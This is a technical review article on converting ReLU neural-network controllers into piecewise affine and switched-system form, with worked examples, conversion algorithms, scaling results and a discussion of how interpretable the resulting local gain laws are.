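# Neural network controllers rewritten as piecewise affine or switched systems: what becomes understandable and what does not

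## Background: feedback controllers, ReLU networks and affine pieces

A feedback controller measures the state of a physical system, such as the position and speed of a cart, and computes the input to apply next, such as a motor force. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error using a reward, the controller is called a policy. A controller can be a neural network, and a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common type of unit, computes a function made of flat pieces. An engineer can therefore rewrite such a controller exactly as a list of regions of the state space, with a simple formula for each. Several authors hold that this list makes the controller easier to understand. How much it helps depends on what the list contains and what the reader wants to know.

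### Why engineers can read a gain matrix

The simplest feedback law is linear. It has the form u = Kx, where x lists the measured state variables, u lists the inputs, and the gain matrix K has one row for each input and one column for each state variable. For a single input the product is just a weighted sum, and the course notes *State-Feedback Control* write it out that way, with one gain per variable: k1x1 + k2x2 and so on. (The notes subtract the sum from a reference signal, so their gains carry the opposite sign.)

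Suppose a one-kilogram cart is a distance p from its mark and moving at velocity v, and the controller applies the force u = −2p − 3v. An engineer can see immediately what each gain does. The −2 acts like a spring, pulling the cart back with two newtons for every metre, and the −3 acts like a damper that resists motion. The gains also determine how the cart moves. Its acceleration is −2p − 3v, so its displacement decays as a combination of e^(−t) and e^(−2t), without oscillating. If the damping gain were 1 instead of 3, the cart would swing back and forth around the mark before settling.

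For a plant that moves in discrete steps, x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k), the same substitution gives x(k+1) = (A + BK) x(k). The state returns to zero from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of A + BK have magnitude below one. According to FBSwiki's *State Feedback*, a textbook chapter summary, a designer can choose K to place these eigenvalues anywhere if the input can steer the plant from any state to any other.

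Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, write that linear policies are appealing because their coefficients summarise the whole policy, each coefficient measures the influence of one variable, and the same explanation holds for every input. They add that the variables must mean something to the reader. This is true of a joint angle but not of a single camera pixel. A piecewise controller has no single explanation for every input, because its gains change whenever the state crosses a boundary between pieces.

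### A network small enough to draw

A ReLU unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, z, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. A ReLU network feeds layers of such units into one another and finishes with a weighted sum. Here is a complete controller with one measured variable and two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x + 1), h2 = max(0, x − 1), u = 1 − h1 + h2.

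Its graph is flat at height 1 up to x = −1, falls in a straight line through the origin to −1 at x = 1, and stays flat after that.

| Region | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Affine law |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | inactive | inactive | u = 1 |
| −1 < x ≤ 1 | active | inactive | u = −x |
| x > 1 | active | active | u = −1 |

Each row has its own activation pattern, the list of which units are active. A region is the set of inputs that share one pattern. It is an interval when there is one variable and a convex polyhedron, a body with flat faces and no dents, when there are several. In region i the controller applies the affine law u = K_i x + d_i, with gain matrix K_i and offset d_i. The middle row has gain −1 and offset 0, while the outer rows have gain 0 and offsets 1 and −1. A function is piecewise affine, or PWA, if it can be described by a finite list of polyhedral regions with an affine law for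 each.

The rewriting is exact because, once the pattern is fixed, every unit either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero. Both operations are affine, and a chain of affine operations is affine. Two units allow four patterns, but the table has three rows because no x is both below −1 and above 1. In general, n units allow up to 2^n patterns, many of which no input produces. Additional layers make the boundaries more complicated. *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka, 2020) illustrates this with two layers of four units. The first layer cuts the plane along straight lines, and the boundaries from the second layer bend wherever they cross those lines.

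Now connect the controller to a plant, say x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k), whose state grows by a fifth at every step if nothing holds it back. Substituting the three laws gives three update rules:

- x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + 1 when x(k) ≤ −1
- x(k+1) = 0.2 x(k) when −1 < x(k) ≤ 1
- x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − 1 when x(k) > 1

Each rule is a mode, and the switching rule maps each state to the region and law that apply there. The modes and the switching rule together form a switched affine system. *A Compositional Algorithm for Computing a Switched System Representation* (García Soto and Prabhakar, 2025) gives the general form for a linear plant: x(k+1) = (A + BK_i) x(k) + B d_i when x(k) lies in region i. If the plant is nonlinear, the controller is still piecewise affine but the closed loop generally is not.

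### Gain schedules and controllers solved in advance

Control engineers were using gain scheduling, which applies different controller gains under different conditions, long before anyone converted trained networks to piecewise affine form. Leith and Leithead (2000), in *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design*, trace much of its classical theory to the 1960s and count it among the most popular approaches to nonlinear control, with uses from aerospace to process control. *Research on gain scheduling* (2000) draws its early examples from flight control and car engines.

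*Gain-Scheduled Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Guerrero, Lakshminarayanan and Rojas, 2025) describes gain scheduling as follows. The engineer approximates the plant by a linear model around each of several steady operating points and designs a linear controller for each model. While the plant runs, a measured quantity called the scheduling variable determines which gains apply. *Gain Scheduling* (Bernhardsson and Åström) gives Mach number and dynamic pressure as examples, and advises choosing variables that reflect changes in the plant's dynamics. The resulting controller covers a wide operating range while "retaining linear design intuition" (Guerrero et al., 2025).

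A ReLU controller resembles a gain schedule in its gains, but less so in its boundaries. The engineer who designs a gain schedule picks the scheduling variable and the ranges, so the switching rule is as easy to read as the gains. Training sets the boundaries in a ReLU controller. Each boundary marks where a hidden unit switches on, generally where a weighted sum of all the state variables crosses a threshold, and no one chose that sum because it tracks a change in the plant.

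Explicit model predictive control is more similar to a ReLU network controller, because its regions also come from a calculation. Ordinary model predictive control (MPC) solves an optimisation problem at every time step. It uses a model of the plant to find the sequence of inputs with the lowest cost over the next N steps, within limits on states and inputs, then applies the first input. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, the best input is a PWA function of the current state. In explicit MPC, an engineer computes this whole function in advance and stores it, so the running controller only has to find the region containing the current state and apply that region's law. The drawback is that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the horizon N and the number of constraints, as Karg and Lucia (2018) note in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of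 Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*.

The two-unit network is an explicit MPC law. For the plant x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k), with inputs limited to between −1 and 1, it computes the u(k) that minimises x(k+1)² + 0.2 u(k)². Without the limit, the best input would be −x(k), and the limit cuts this off at −1 and 1.

Karg and Lucia proved the general case by combining two earlier results. The first is that any continuous PWA function with a single output is the difference of two convex PWA functions. In the small example, these are 1 + max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x + 1). The second is that a ReLU network can represent a convex PWA function exactly. If the function is the maximum of r affine functions, the network needs depth r and width n_x + 1, where n_x is the number of state variables. Two such networks for each control input can therefore reproduce any explicit MPC law, provided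 that invertible affine rescalings map its states into the unit cube and its control inputs to positive numbers. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In practice, Karg and Lucia train networks to approximate MPC laws and then assess the result with statistical tests.

Their motive was to save memory. In a network with two inputs and ten units per layer, each additional layer adds 110 numbers to store but multiplies by 25 the lower bound that Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka quote for the maximum number of regions. A network can therefore be a compact replacement for a stored MPC table, but converting it back into a table to read it loses the memory saving.

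### The claim and a yardstick for it

García Soto and Prabhakar developed their conversion algorithm mainly for verification, because existing methods for proving stability and safety apply once the closed loop is a switched affine system. They also write in the introduction that the representation will give insight into the function a network computes, "thereby enhancing their interpretability", but they do not test this. They measure the algorithm's running time in experiments, establish the stability of a two-variable loop with eight regions in a worked example, and leave the benefit for interpretability to future work in the last sentence of the conclusion.

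Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, make a similar claim for policies from reinforcement learning. They have a good argument against the usual alternative, distillation, which trains a simpler model to imitate the network. The simpler model performs worse and is not guaranteed to make the same decisions. Exact rewriting avoids both problems, and they call the network "highly interpretable" within each region. But they concede that their explanations are "arguably not very satisfying", because the inequalities are many and complicated, and that real users have yet to evaluate them.

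Other papers also raise concerns about size. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) says that a region-by-region format might make networks interpretable, but warns that it might be exponentially larger than the network. *REALM* (2026) starts from the view that the exact partition can be too fine for a person to interpret, and proposes merging regions by fitting one simple approximate law to a whole group of them.

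Checking whether a controller is interpretable requires a precise definition of the term, which Wabartha and Pineau provide. They argue that piecewise linearity is not enough and list six properties that an interpretable piecewise-linear policy should ideally have. They call the law in one region a sub-policy. The table compares the two-unit controller against these properties.

| Property | What it asks for | The two-unit controller |
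|---|---|---|
| Transparent sub-policy | The reader can follow how the law turns a state into an input | Yes: u = 1, u = −x or u = −1 |
| Transparent assignment | The reader can follow how a state leads to the choice of law | Yes: compare x with −1 and 1 |
| Separation | A single law acts at each step | Yes |
| Counterfactual reasoning | The reader can compare the law in use with the others | Yes: there are only three |
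| Generalisation | The same law serves similar states | Yes: u = −1 serves every x above 1 |
| Causality | The reader can justify the influence of each variable on success at the task | No: the laws contain no information about the task |

Wabartha and Pineau propose these as desiderata and acknowledge that interpretability is partly subjective. They judge that ordinary ReLU networks fail on counterfactual reasoning and generalisation, because these networks contain a huge number of laws that each apply to few states. Even their own HyperCombinator, a network designed to use a small, fixed number of laws, does not assign laws to states transparently or provide a causal account. They accept that it does not fully explain why the policy took an action.

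The six properties cover three different things a reader may want from a controller: an exact formula for the control input, a prediction of what the plant will do, and a reason for the choice. The small example is enough to show that these differ. The formula is exactly u = −1 at both x = 4 and x = 6, but the predictions are opposite. From 4 the state falls to 3.8, then 3.56, enters the middle region at the eighth step, and then shrinks quickly towards zero. From 6 it rises to 6.2, then 6.44, and never comes back. The boundary is x = 5, where the plant's growth and the controller's push cancel. That value is not in the controller's table, so a reader can find it only by combining the control law with the plant.

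The same table of laws can arise for different reasons, so the table alone does not explain why the controller behaves as it does. If the three laws came from the MPC problem above, the engineer knows that the input stays at −1 above x = 1 because the problem's input limit is active there. If reinforcement learning produced the same laws, the flat piece might reflect a motor limit in the simulator, a penalty on effort, or a shortage of training data beyond x = 1.

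## How a network is converted into regions and affine laws

The table for the two-unit controller took a few lines of algebra. A controller with dozens of units in several layers needs the same algebra, organized more systematically, plus a search for the activation patterns that some state produces. The algebra for one pattern is quick, and nearly all the computation goes into the search.

### The law and the region for one pattern

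Layer l of a network takes the outputs h_(l−1) of the previous layer, with h_0 = x, and computes z_l = W_l h_(l−1) + b_l, where W_l is a matrix of weights and b_l is a vector of biases. The ReLUs then produce h_l = max(0, z_l). The controller outputs u = W_(L+1) h_L + b_(L+1), where L is the last hidden layer.

Now fix an activation pattern. Robinson, Rasheed and San (2019), in *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks*, account for the inactive units by copying the layer's matrix and setting their rows to zero. In symbols, h_l = S_l z_l, where S_l is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The maximum has disappeared, so the layers multiply out. If z_l = G_l x + g_l, then

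- G_(l+1) = W_(l+1) S_l G_l
- g_(l+1) = W_(l+1) S_l g_l + b_(l+1)

starting from G_1 = W_1 and g_1 = b_1. At the output layer, G_(L+1) is the gain matrix K_i and g_(L+1) is the offset d_i. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, prove this by induction over the layers. Their proof also covers leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative sums instead of removing them. The zeros in S_l then become small slopes.

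The middle row of the two-unit controller, where only the first unit is active, provides a quick check. The controller's weights are W_1 = [1; 1] and W_2 = [−1, 1], and its biases are b_1 = [1; −1] and b_2 = 1. The gain is (−1)(1) + (1)(0) = −1 and the offset is (−1)(1) + 1 = 0, so u = −x, as before.

The same calculation also gives the region. Unit j of layer l is active when row j of G_l x + g_l is positive and inactive otherwise. G_l and g_l depend only on the activation pattern of the earlier layers, which is already fixed, so each condition is a linear inequality in x. Each inequality defines a half-space, and the region is the intersection of these half-spaces, which is a convex polyhedron.

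This gives one inequality for every hidden unit, and many of them follow from the others. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, derive the same polyhedra for neural controllers and discard the redundant inequalities. The remaining list can be fairly short. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, cite a result that when flat boundaries divide a p-dimensional space, the average region has at most 2p faces. With four state variables, the average region therefore needs at most eight inequalities, even if the network has hundreds of units.

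To find out what the controller does near one particular state, an engineer can run that state through the network, note which units are active and multiply out the matrices. This gives the affine law that applies there and the exact set of states that share the same activation pattern, without the need to list any other region.

### Why later boundaries bend

A first-layer unit has a flat boundary because its sum is a single affine function of x. The formula for a later unit's sum depends on which earlier units are active, so it changes from region to region.

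Suppose two first-layer units output max(0, x1) and max(0, x2), and a second-layer unit computes the sum z = max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) − 1. Where x1 and x2 are both positive, z is zero on the sloping line x1 + x2 = 1. Where only x1 is positive, the second term vanishes and z is zero on the vertical line x1 = 1. Where only x2 is positive, z is zero on the horizontal line x2 = 1. These pieces form the unit's boundary, which is unbroken and has corners at (1, 0) and (0, 1), both on first-layer boundaries.

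Crossing an earlier unit's boundary adds a multiple of that unit's sum to z, the later unit's sum, or removes it. The earlier unit's sum is zero on its own boundary, so the old and new formulas for z agree there and the later unit's boundary cannot jump. The formulas differ away from the earlier boundary, so the later boundary changes angle where the two meet.

Bent boundaries are awkward to compute with, but every new boundary is flat within any one region of the earlier layers, and the conversion algorithms all use this fact.

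### Splitting regions layer by layer

The algorithm of Robinson and colleagues works through the network from input to output, keeping a growing list of regions. Each entry consists of a polyhedron and the affine map that the network has computed on that polyhedron so far.

1. Start with one entry, the whole state space, whose map leaves x unchanged.
2. At a layer of weights and biases, multiply every map by the layer's matrix and add its biases. The regions stay as they are.
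3. At a layer of ReLUs, take each region and check whether the boundary of each unit passes through it. If a boundary does, split the region in two by adding the unit's inequality to one copy and the reversed inequality to the other.
4. Pick a point inside each new region, see which sums are negative there and set those rows of the map to zero.
5. Go on to the next layer. After the last one, the list holds every region with its K_i and d_i.

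The check in step 3 is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Here it is used only to find whether any point satisfies the constraints, so it needs no real objective. To reduce the number of checks, the algorithm stores the regions in a tree and tests each parent region before its parts, because a boundary that does not cross a region cannot cross any of its parts.

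In the bent-boundary example, the line x1 = 0 splits the plane in two and x2 = 0 splits both halves, which makes four quadrants. The second-layer boundary misses the quadrant where x1 and x2 are both negative, because z is −1 throughout it. It cuts each of the other three in two, so the final list has seven regions.

More recent tools process the layers in the same order but search differently within each parent region. Wei and colleagues and Yarbrough and colleagues both start from one sub-region, step across each of its faces into the neighbouring sub-regions, and repeat this from each new sub-region until they find no new ones. This search finds every sub-region. Because the parent is convex, a straight line from a known sub-region to any other stays inside it, and after a small shift the line crosses one boundary at a time. The search makes each of these crossings, so it reaches the other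 sub-region.

Yarbrough and colleagues also use the tree of parents and children to divide the work among processors. The sub-regions of one parent never overlap those of another, so separate processors can search them without a shared list of visited sub-regions.

### Converting layers separately and composing them

García Soto and Prabhakar convert each layer separately, as a function of that layer's inputs, and then join the resulting tables, instead of carrying regions through the network.

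To convert a layer, the algorithm starts with one region that contains every possible input y to the layer and has the law Wy + b. For each unit in turn, it splits every region by the sign of the unit's sum, sets the unit's row of the law to zero where the sum is negative, and drops any empty regions.

To join two tables, the algorithm pairs every region P of the earlier table with every region Q of the later one. Suppose the law in P is Ax + b and the law in Q is Cy + d. The joined region consists of the states x in P for which Ax + b is in Q. Its law is C(Ax + b) + d, so the new gain matrix is CA and the new offset is Cb + d. If the joined region is empty, the algorithm discards it.

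The order of joining does not affect the result, because function composition is associative. The user supplies the order as a binary tree with the layers as its leaves. With a balanced tree for four layers, one processor can join layers 1 and 2 while another joins layers 3 and 4, and the two results are then joined. If the tree is lopsided, so that layers 3 and 4 are joined first, then layer 2 is added, then layer 1, the joins must run in sequence.

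The tree also helps when an engineer retrains part of the controller on new data. If only layer 4 has changed, the balanced tree requires a new table for that layer and two new joins, while the lopsided one requires three. For L layers, the number of joins grows with log L in a balanced tree and with L in a lopsided one. The saving in time is probably smaller than the saving in joins, because every update repeats the final join, which covers the whole network and is often the largest. Ordinary training also adjusts all the layers at once, so nothing can be reused afterward. García Soto and Prabhakar's tabulated run times include no comparison of different trees and no update.

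A drawback of converting layers in isolation is that the table for a later layer covers inputs the layer never receives, such as negative values, which a ReLU cannot output.

### A worked example with five regions

García Soto and Prabhakar illustrate their method on a controller with two state variables, two hidden units and two control inputs. The weights are W_1 = [0.7, −0.7; 0.7, 0.7] and W_2 = [0.86, −0.5; 0.5, 0.86], and all biases are zero. They define a network with ReLUs on the output layer too, so neither control input can be negative.

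The example is small enough to convert by hand. The hidden sums are 0.7(x1 − x2) and 0.7(x1 + x2). Each is zero along one diagonal of the plane, and the two diagonals divide the plane into four cones. The two output units may split each cone further.

In the right-hand cone, both hidden units are active, so the output sums are W_2 W_1 x, or 0.252x1 − 0.952x2 and 0.952x1 + 0.252x2. The second sum is positive throughout the cone, but the first changes sign on the line x2 = 0.265x1, which splits the cone in two.

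In the upper cone, only the second hidden unit is active, and the output sums are −0.35(x1 + x2) and 0.602(x1 + x2). The first is negative and the second positive everywhere in the cone, so the cone remains a single region.

**Lower cone, only the first hidden unit active.** The sums are 0.602(x1 − x2) and 0.35(x1 − x2), both positive, and again nothing splits.

**Left-hand cone, neither hidden unit active.** Both outputs are zero.

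| Region | Active hidden units | Active output units | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −x1 < x2 < 0.265x1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.252x1 − 0.952x2 | 0.952x1 + 0.252x2 |
| 0.265x1 < x2 < x1 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.952x1 + 0.252x2 |
| −x2 < x1 < x2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.602x1 + 0.602x2 |
| x2 < x1 < −x2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.602x1 − 0.602x2 | 0.35x1 − 0.35x2 |
| x1 < x2 < −x1 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

Neighbouring laws agree on their shared boundary, as they should. For example, the second and third rows both give u1 = 0 and u2 = 1.204 at (1, 1). The second row also matches the only complete gain matrix that García Soto and Prabhakar print for the whole network, [0, 0; 0.952, 0.252].

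The hand calculation gives five regions with interior points, each with its own law. The paper lists eight regions, of which five have their own laws and three share one. It writes out the inequalities for only one of them, so any explanation of the extra regions is a guess. One possible cause is that the algorithm includes the boundary on both sides of every split. In the left-hand cone the hidden outputs are (0, 0), which lies on the edge of all four regions of the second layer. Joining the tables would then list this cone four times and bring the total to eight. This cannot fully explain the paper's list, because four regions would then share a law instead of three. Duplicates and boundary slivers do not change the control input at any state, but they make a raw region count an unreliable measure of how much there is to read.

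### How far conversion scales

Robinson and colleagues tested their algorithm on networks with random weights, at most four inputs and up to three layers. The largest had 31,835 regions, and a parallel version of the algorithm converted it in about a minute on a six-core desktop computer. With more inputs, the number of regions grew so quickly that run times became impractical. The time to process a layer was roughly proportional to the number of regions found, and for a given number of regions, adding inputs made little difference. Robinson and colleagues infer that run time depends more on the number of linear programs than on their size.

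García Soto and Prabhakar also used randomly generated networks. Three of those in their table have five layers with at most seven units each, but they have 10, 6,519 and 12,787 regions. The theoretical limits listed beside these counts correspond to 2^23, 2^25 and 2^28 patterns, which implies that the networks have 23, 25 and 28 units in total. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how many laws its table will contain, since the network with 25 units has thousands of regions and the one with 23 has only 10.

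They conclude that run time is proportional to the number of regions, but their figures fit this only loosely. A four-layer network with 205 regions took 12.3 seconds, and the one with 6,519 regions took only 18.2 seconds. The joining step may explain this, since it examines every pair of regions, including pairs that turn out to be empty. In the 12,787-region case, joining took 138 seconds and converting the individual layers took 0.02 seconds.

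Yarbrough and colleagues report much larger conversions. They ran Hyperlyve on a 64-core processor, mostly using networks from a verification competition. These include ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and two networks from reinforcement learning.

| Source | Network | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues | random, at most 4 inputs | 31,835 | about a minute |
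| García Soto and Prabhakar | random, 5 layers of at most 7 units | 12,787 | 138 s |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | LunarLander, 8 inputs, 2 layers of 64 units | 734 | 4.6 s |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | ACAS Xu, 5 inputs, 6 layers of 50 units | 39,835 | 8.0 s |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Rejoin, 8 inputs, 2 layers of 256 units | 6,370,164 | 940 s |

The times were measured on different machines, so they don't compare the algorithms fairly. Yarbrough and colleagues do compare Hyperlyve with two other exact tools, RPM and Relucent, under the same one-hour limit, and neither finished the Rejoin network. The headline claim that Hyperlyve is over 150 times faster comes from ACAS Xu, where Relucent took 1,212 seconds. RPM took 350 seconds on the same network, 44 times as long as Hyperlyve, and was slightly faster than Hyperlyve on LunarLander. Hyperlyve's advantage appears when there are many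 regions to divide among the processors.

Hyperlyve's counts also cover only a bounded domain. A network can have few regions inside a small box of states and many more outside it, so a count means little without the box. This restriction is often harmless for a controller, because the plant has a limited operating range.

The number of regions in a fixed box rises steeply with the number of inputs. Wei and colleagues trained networks with a single layer of 64 units and counted their regions over the range −1 to 1 in every input. They found 742 regions with two inputs, 15,800 with three, 188,312 with four and 2,149,855 with five. For each region, their search may run one linear program for every unit whose boundary could separate that region from a neighbour. This could mean well over a hundred million programs for the five-input network. They acknowledge that this may make the search infeasible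 for wide or deep networks and high-dimensional domains.

Any algorithm that lists every region has a run time that grows at least linearly with the number of regions, and *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) already reports a linear run time. Counting the regions without listing them is also hard. Yarbrough and colleagues note that it is #P-complete even with one hidden layer, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. For two or more hidden layers, *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) derives a hardness result that is strong evidence that the exponent in the run time must grow with the number of inputs.

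Software can also be less exact than the algebra. Yarbrough and colleagues test whether a candidate region exists by computing the largest ball that fits inside it. They discard the candidate if the radius is below a small tolerance, which could eliminate a real but extremely thin region. They also report that RPM returns incorrect results when many boundaries pass through the origin, as they do in networks without biases, such as the five-cone controller. Hyperlyve accounts for this case by simultaneously switching all the units that share a boundary.

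The controller must also consist of affine pieces. Convolutions, skip connections and batch normalisation with frozen statistics meet this condition, as do fixed limits on the control input, which Karg and Lucia build into a network by adding two ReLU layers. Smooth units such as tanh are not piecewise affine. The neural controllers in Hyperlyve's stability experiments use tanh, so the tool converts only a separate ReLU network that certifies stability, not the controller.

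## What a single affine law tells the reader

An engineer who has the law for one region can read it much like an ordinary gain matrix. Suppose the controller for the one-kilogram cart also measures the motor temperature T, and its law in some region is

u = −2p − 3v + 0T + 0.5.

The first two gains are the spring and damper from the earlier cart law, and each describes how the force responds to one variable while the others stay fixed. The zero coefficient means that temperature does not affect the force within this region. However, Wabartha and Pineau point out that a variable with a zero coefficient in a law can still help select that law.

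### Offsets and flat laws

The offset is the control input that the law gives when every state variable is zero. Here it is 0.5 newtons, so the force on a stationary cart is zero at p = 0.25 instead of at the mark. This reading is valid only if the region contains those states. If the region covers only positions between 4 and 5 metres, the offset is an extrapolation, and the same law is easier to interpret when written around a state inside the region: u = −7.5 − 2(p − 4) − 3v. At 4 metres, the controller pushes a stationary cart to the left with 7.5 newtons, and the gains give the change in force as position and velocity move away from that state.

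Showing only the gains and dropping the offset, as many explanation methods do, loses information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) explains that a law with D inputs has D + 1 numbers, so D scores cannot summarise it. The paper also shows that the offset is a sum with one term for each bias in the network. In the two-unit controller, the offset for x > 1 is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, where the terms come from the first hidden unit, the second hidden unit and the output. In the middle region the second unit is inactive and the other two terms cancel, so the offset is −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 even though both biases are nonzero.

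If all the gains are zero, the controller applies a constant input. This is how saturation appears in the table, as in u = −1 for x > 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses a similar function, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), as an argument against gradients as explanations. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output. For a controller, the zero gain is useful because it shows that the controller will not correct a small disturbance, and the region's inequality, x > 1, explains why the input is at its limit.

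### Five laws in words

The two-input controller of García Soto and Prabhakar has no biases, so all five of its offsets are zero. Doubling the state doubles both control inputs, and which law applies depends only on the direction of the state.

When x1 is positive and x2 lies between −x1 and 0.265x1, both control inputs are nonzero. The first depends mainly on x2, with gain −0.952, and the second mainly on x1, with gain 0.952. Once x2 rises above 0.265x1, the first input stays at zero while the second keeps the same formula.

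In the upper cone the first input is still zero, and the second is 0.602(x1 + x2). Both variables have nonzero gains, but if x1 rises and x2 falls by the same amount, neither input changes. In the lower cone both inputs depend only on x1 − x2, and the first is always 1.72 times the second, so the controller does not vary them independently.

In the left-hand cone, where x1 is below −|x2|, the controller outputs zero. Whether this is safe depends on the plant. The output ReLUs also prevent the controller's output from ever being negative. A reader who sees a formula such as 0.252x1 − 0.952x2 without its region could miss this, because the formula is negative for many states outside that region.

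### How far the reading holds

A region's inequalities also give the distance over which its law remains valid. If a half-space consists of the states with aᵀx ≤ b, a state x inside it is a distance

(b − aᵀx) / ‖a‖

from the boundary, where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. The distance to the region's nearest boundary is the smallest of these values over all its inequalities. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, write this for a ReLU network as the minimum of |z| / ‖∇z‖ over all units, where z is a unit's sum and ∇z lists its coefficients on the network's inputs. There is no need to discard redundant inequalities first, because their boundaries never enter the region and cannot be closer than its nearest face.

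For the two-input controller at the state (1, 0), the calculation is as follows.

| Unit | Sum z | ‖∇z‖ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1 | 0.700 | 0.990 | 0.707 |
| Hidden 2 | 0.700 | 0.990 | 0.707 |
| Output 1 | 0.252 | 0.985 | 0.256 |
| Output 2 | 0.952 | 0.985 | 0.967 |

The law is exact for every state within 0.256 of (1, 0), and at the nearest boundary the first control input switches off.

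This distance is for the worst direction. If x1 increases from 1 while x2 stays at zero, the state never leaves the region. The law may also hold beyond the boundary, since Lee and colleagues note that neighbouring regions sometimes have the same coefficients. If one variable is in metres and another in radians, the distance mixes the two, so an engineer may prefer to use sensor errors. When the error in variable j is at most e_j, the law is certain to apply if |z| is greater than the sum of |a_j| e_j for every unit, where a_j is the unit's coefficient on variable j. At (1, 0), this condition holds for errors of 0.2 in both variables (the sum is 0.241 and |z| is 0.252), but fails for errors of 0.25.

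In larger networks the distances tend to be small. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) finds that in a network with random initial weights, the average distance to the nearest boundary is inversely proportional to the number of units. Even after normal training, the regions around data points are too small to give meaningful guarantees, according to *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018). Both that paper and Lee and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pushes boundaries away from the data. In a controller, a single law can stop applying almost immediately. Wabartha and Pineau report that a small ReLU policy applied around 950 different laws in 1,000 time steps.

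### OpenBox: exact laws as explanations

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, an early method for explaining a network's decisions with its exact local laws. OpenBox was designed for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. It computes the weight matrix and offset for an input from its activation pattern, multiplying the layers as before. A softmax function then converts the law's outputs into probabilities. OpenBox uses each row of the matrix to explain one category, and the coefficients of the non-redundant inequalities to explain why the input belongs to its region.

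OpenBox computes a law for each activation pattern that occurs in the training data, without searching for every region. It adds laws later if new inputs produce other patterns. For a fixed set of hidden layers, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of training examples and the number of input variables.

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. They trained small networks, with ten hidden units each, on two pairs of clothing categories: ankle boots and bags, and coats and pullovers. LIME was too slow to process all the test images in 24 hours, so they sampled 600 from each pair. OpenBox reproduced every prediction exactly because it uses the network's own formula. LIME's local models were often wrong, especially for coats and pullovers, and some of the probabilities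 they predicted fell outside 0 to 1.

The other comparisons are more informative because their results do not follow from the algebra. Chu and colleagues compared the explanation for each sampled image with the explanation for its nearest neighbour. OpenBox was more consistent than LIME, whose similarity scores were significantly lower, but OpenBox's exact explanations still differed in direction for about half the images, even though the networks had only ten hidden units. In another test, setting the pixels with the largest weights to zero changed the networks' predictions more when the weights came from OpenBox than when they came from LIME, which is evidence that the exact weights identify influential inputs.

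Exact weights were not always easy to understand. For coats and pullovers they formed a cluttered picture, so Chu and colleagues trained a second network with non-negative, sparse weights. Its weights clearly highlighted collars and shoulders, and test accuracy barely changed (0.867 instead of 0.868). One region of this network contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, so a single law described nearly all of its behaviour on those images. Chu and colleagues judged the pictures themselves and did not test whether the pictures helped other people.

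The algebra carries over to controllers, without the softmax. The weights may even be easier to read, because a controller often has a few named physical variables instead of 784 pixels. The pixel test carries over less well, because a black pixel can stand for missing information, while a speed of zero is a real state that may require a completely different action. A controller's output also changes the next state it receives, and classifiers have no such feedback.

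Later work applies the same local formula to other problems. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) keeps only the units that a given input activates and uses the resulting linear model in its fairness analysis. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) uses more control theory. It linearises a trained network around an operating point, treats the hidden units' outputs as a state vector, and calculates how strongly the inputs drive each internal pattern and how strongly that pattern affects the output. K_i and d_i do not provide this information about the inside of the network.

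### A gain is not a share of the action

The size of a gain depends on the units. In the law u = −2p − 3v, the two gains look similar. If the engineer measures position in centimetres, the position gain becomes −0.02 and the speed gain is 150 times as large, but the controller is the same. Multiplying each gain by the range over which its variable normally moves gives a fairer comparison. If p varies by 1 metre and v by 0.1 metres per second, the force changes by 2 and 0.3 newtons respectively.

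A gain also differs from a contribution, which is the gain multiplied by the variable's current value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments whose total value in ten years is 1.05x1 + 10x2. An extra dollar returns far more in the second investment, but someone who puts $1,000 in the first and $10 in the second will get $1,050 from the first and $100 from the second. For the cart at p = 2 and v = 0.1, the contributions are −4 and −0.3 newtons, so position accounts for most of the force even though speed has the larger gain.

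Ancona and colleagues call the gains a local attribution and the contributions a global one, while *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses the two terms.

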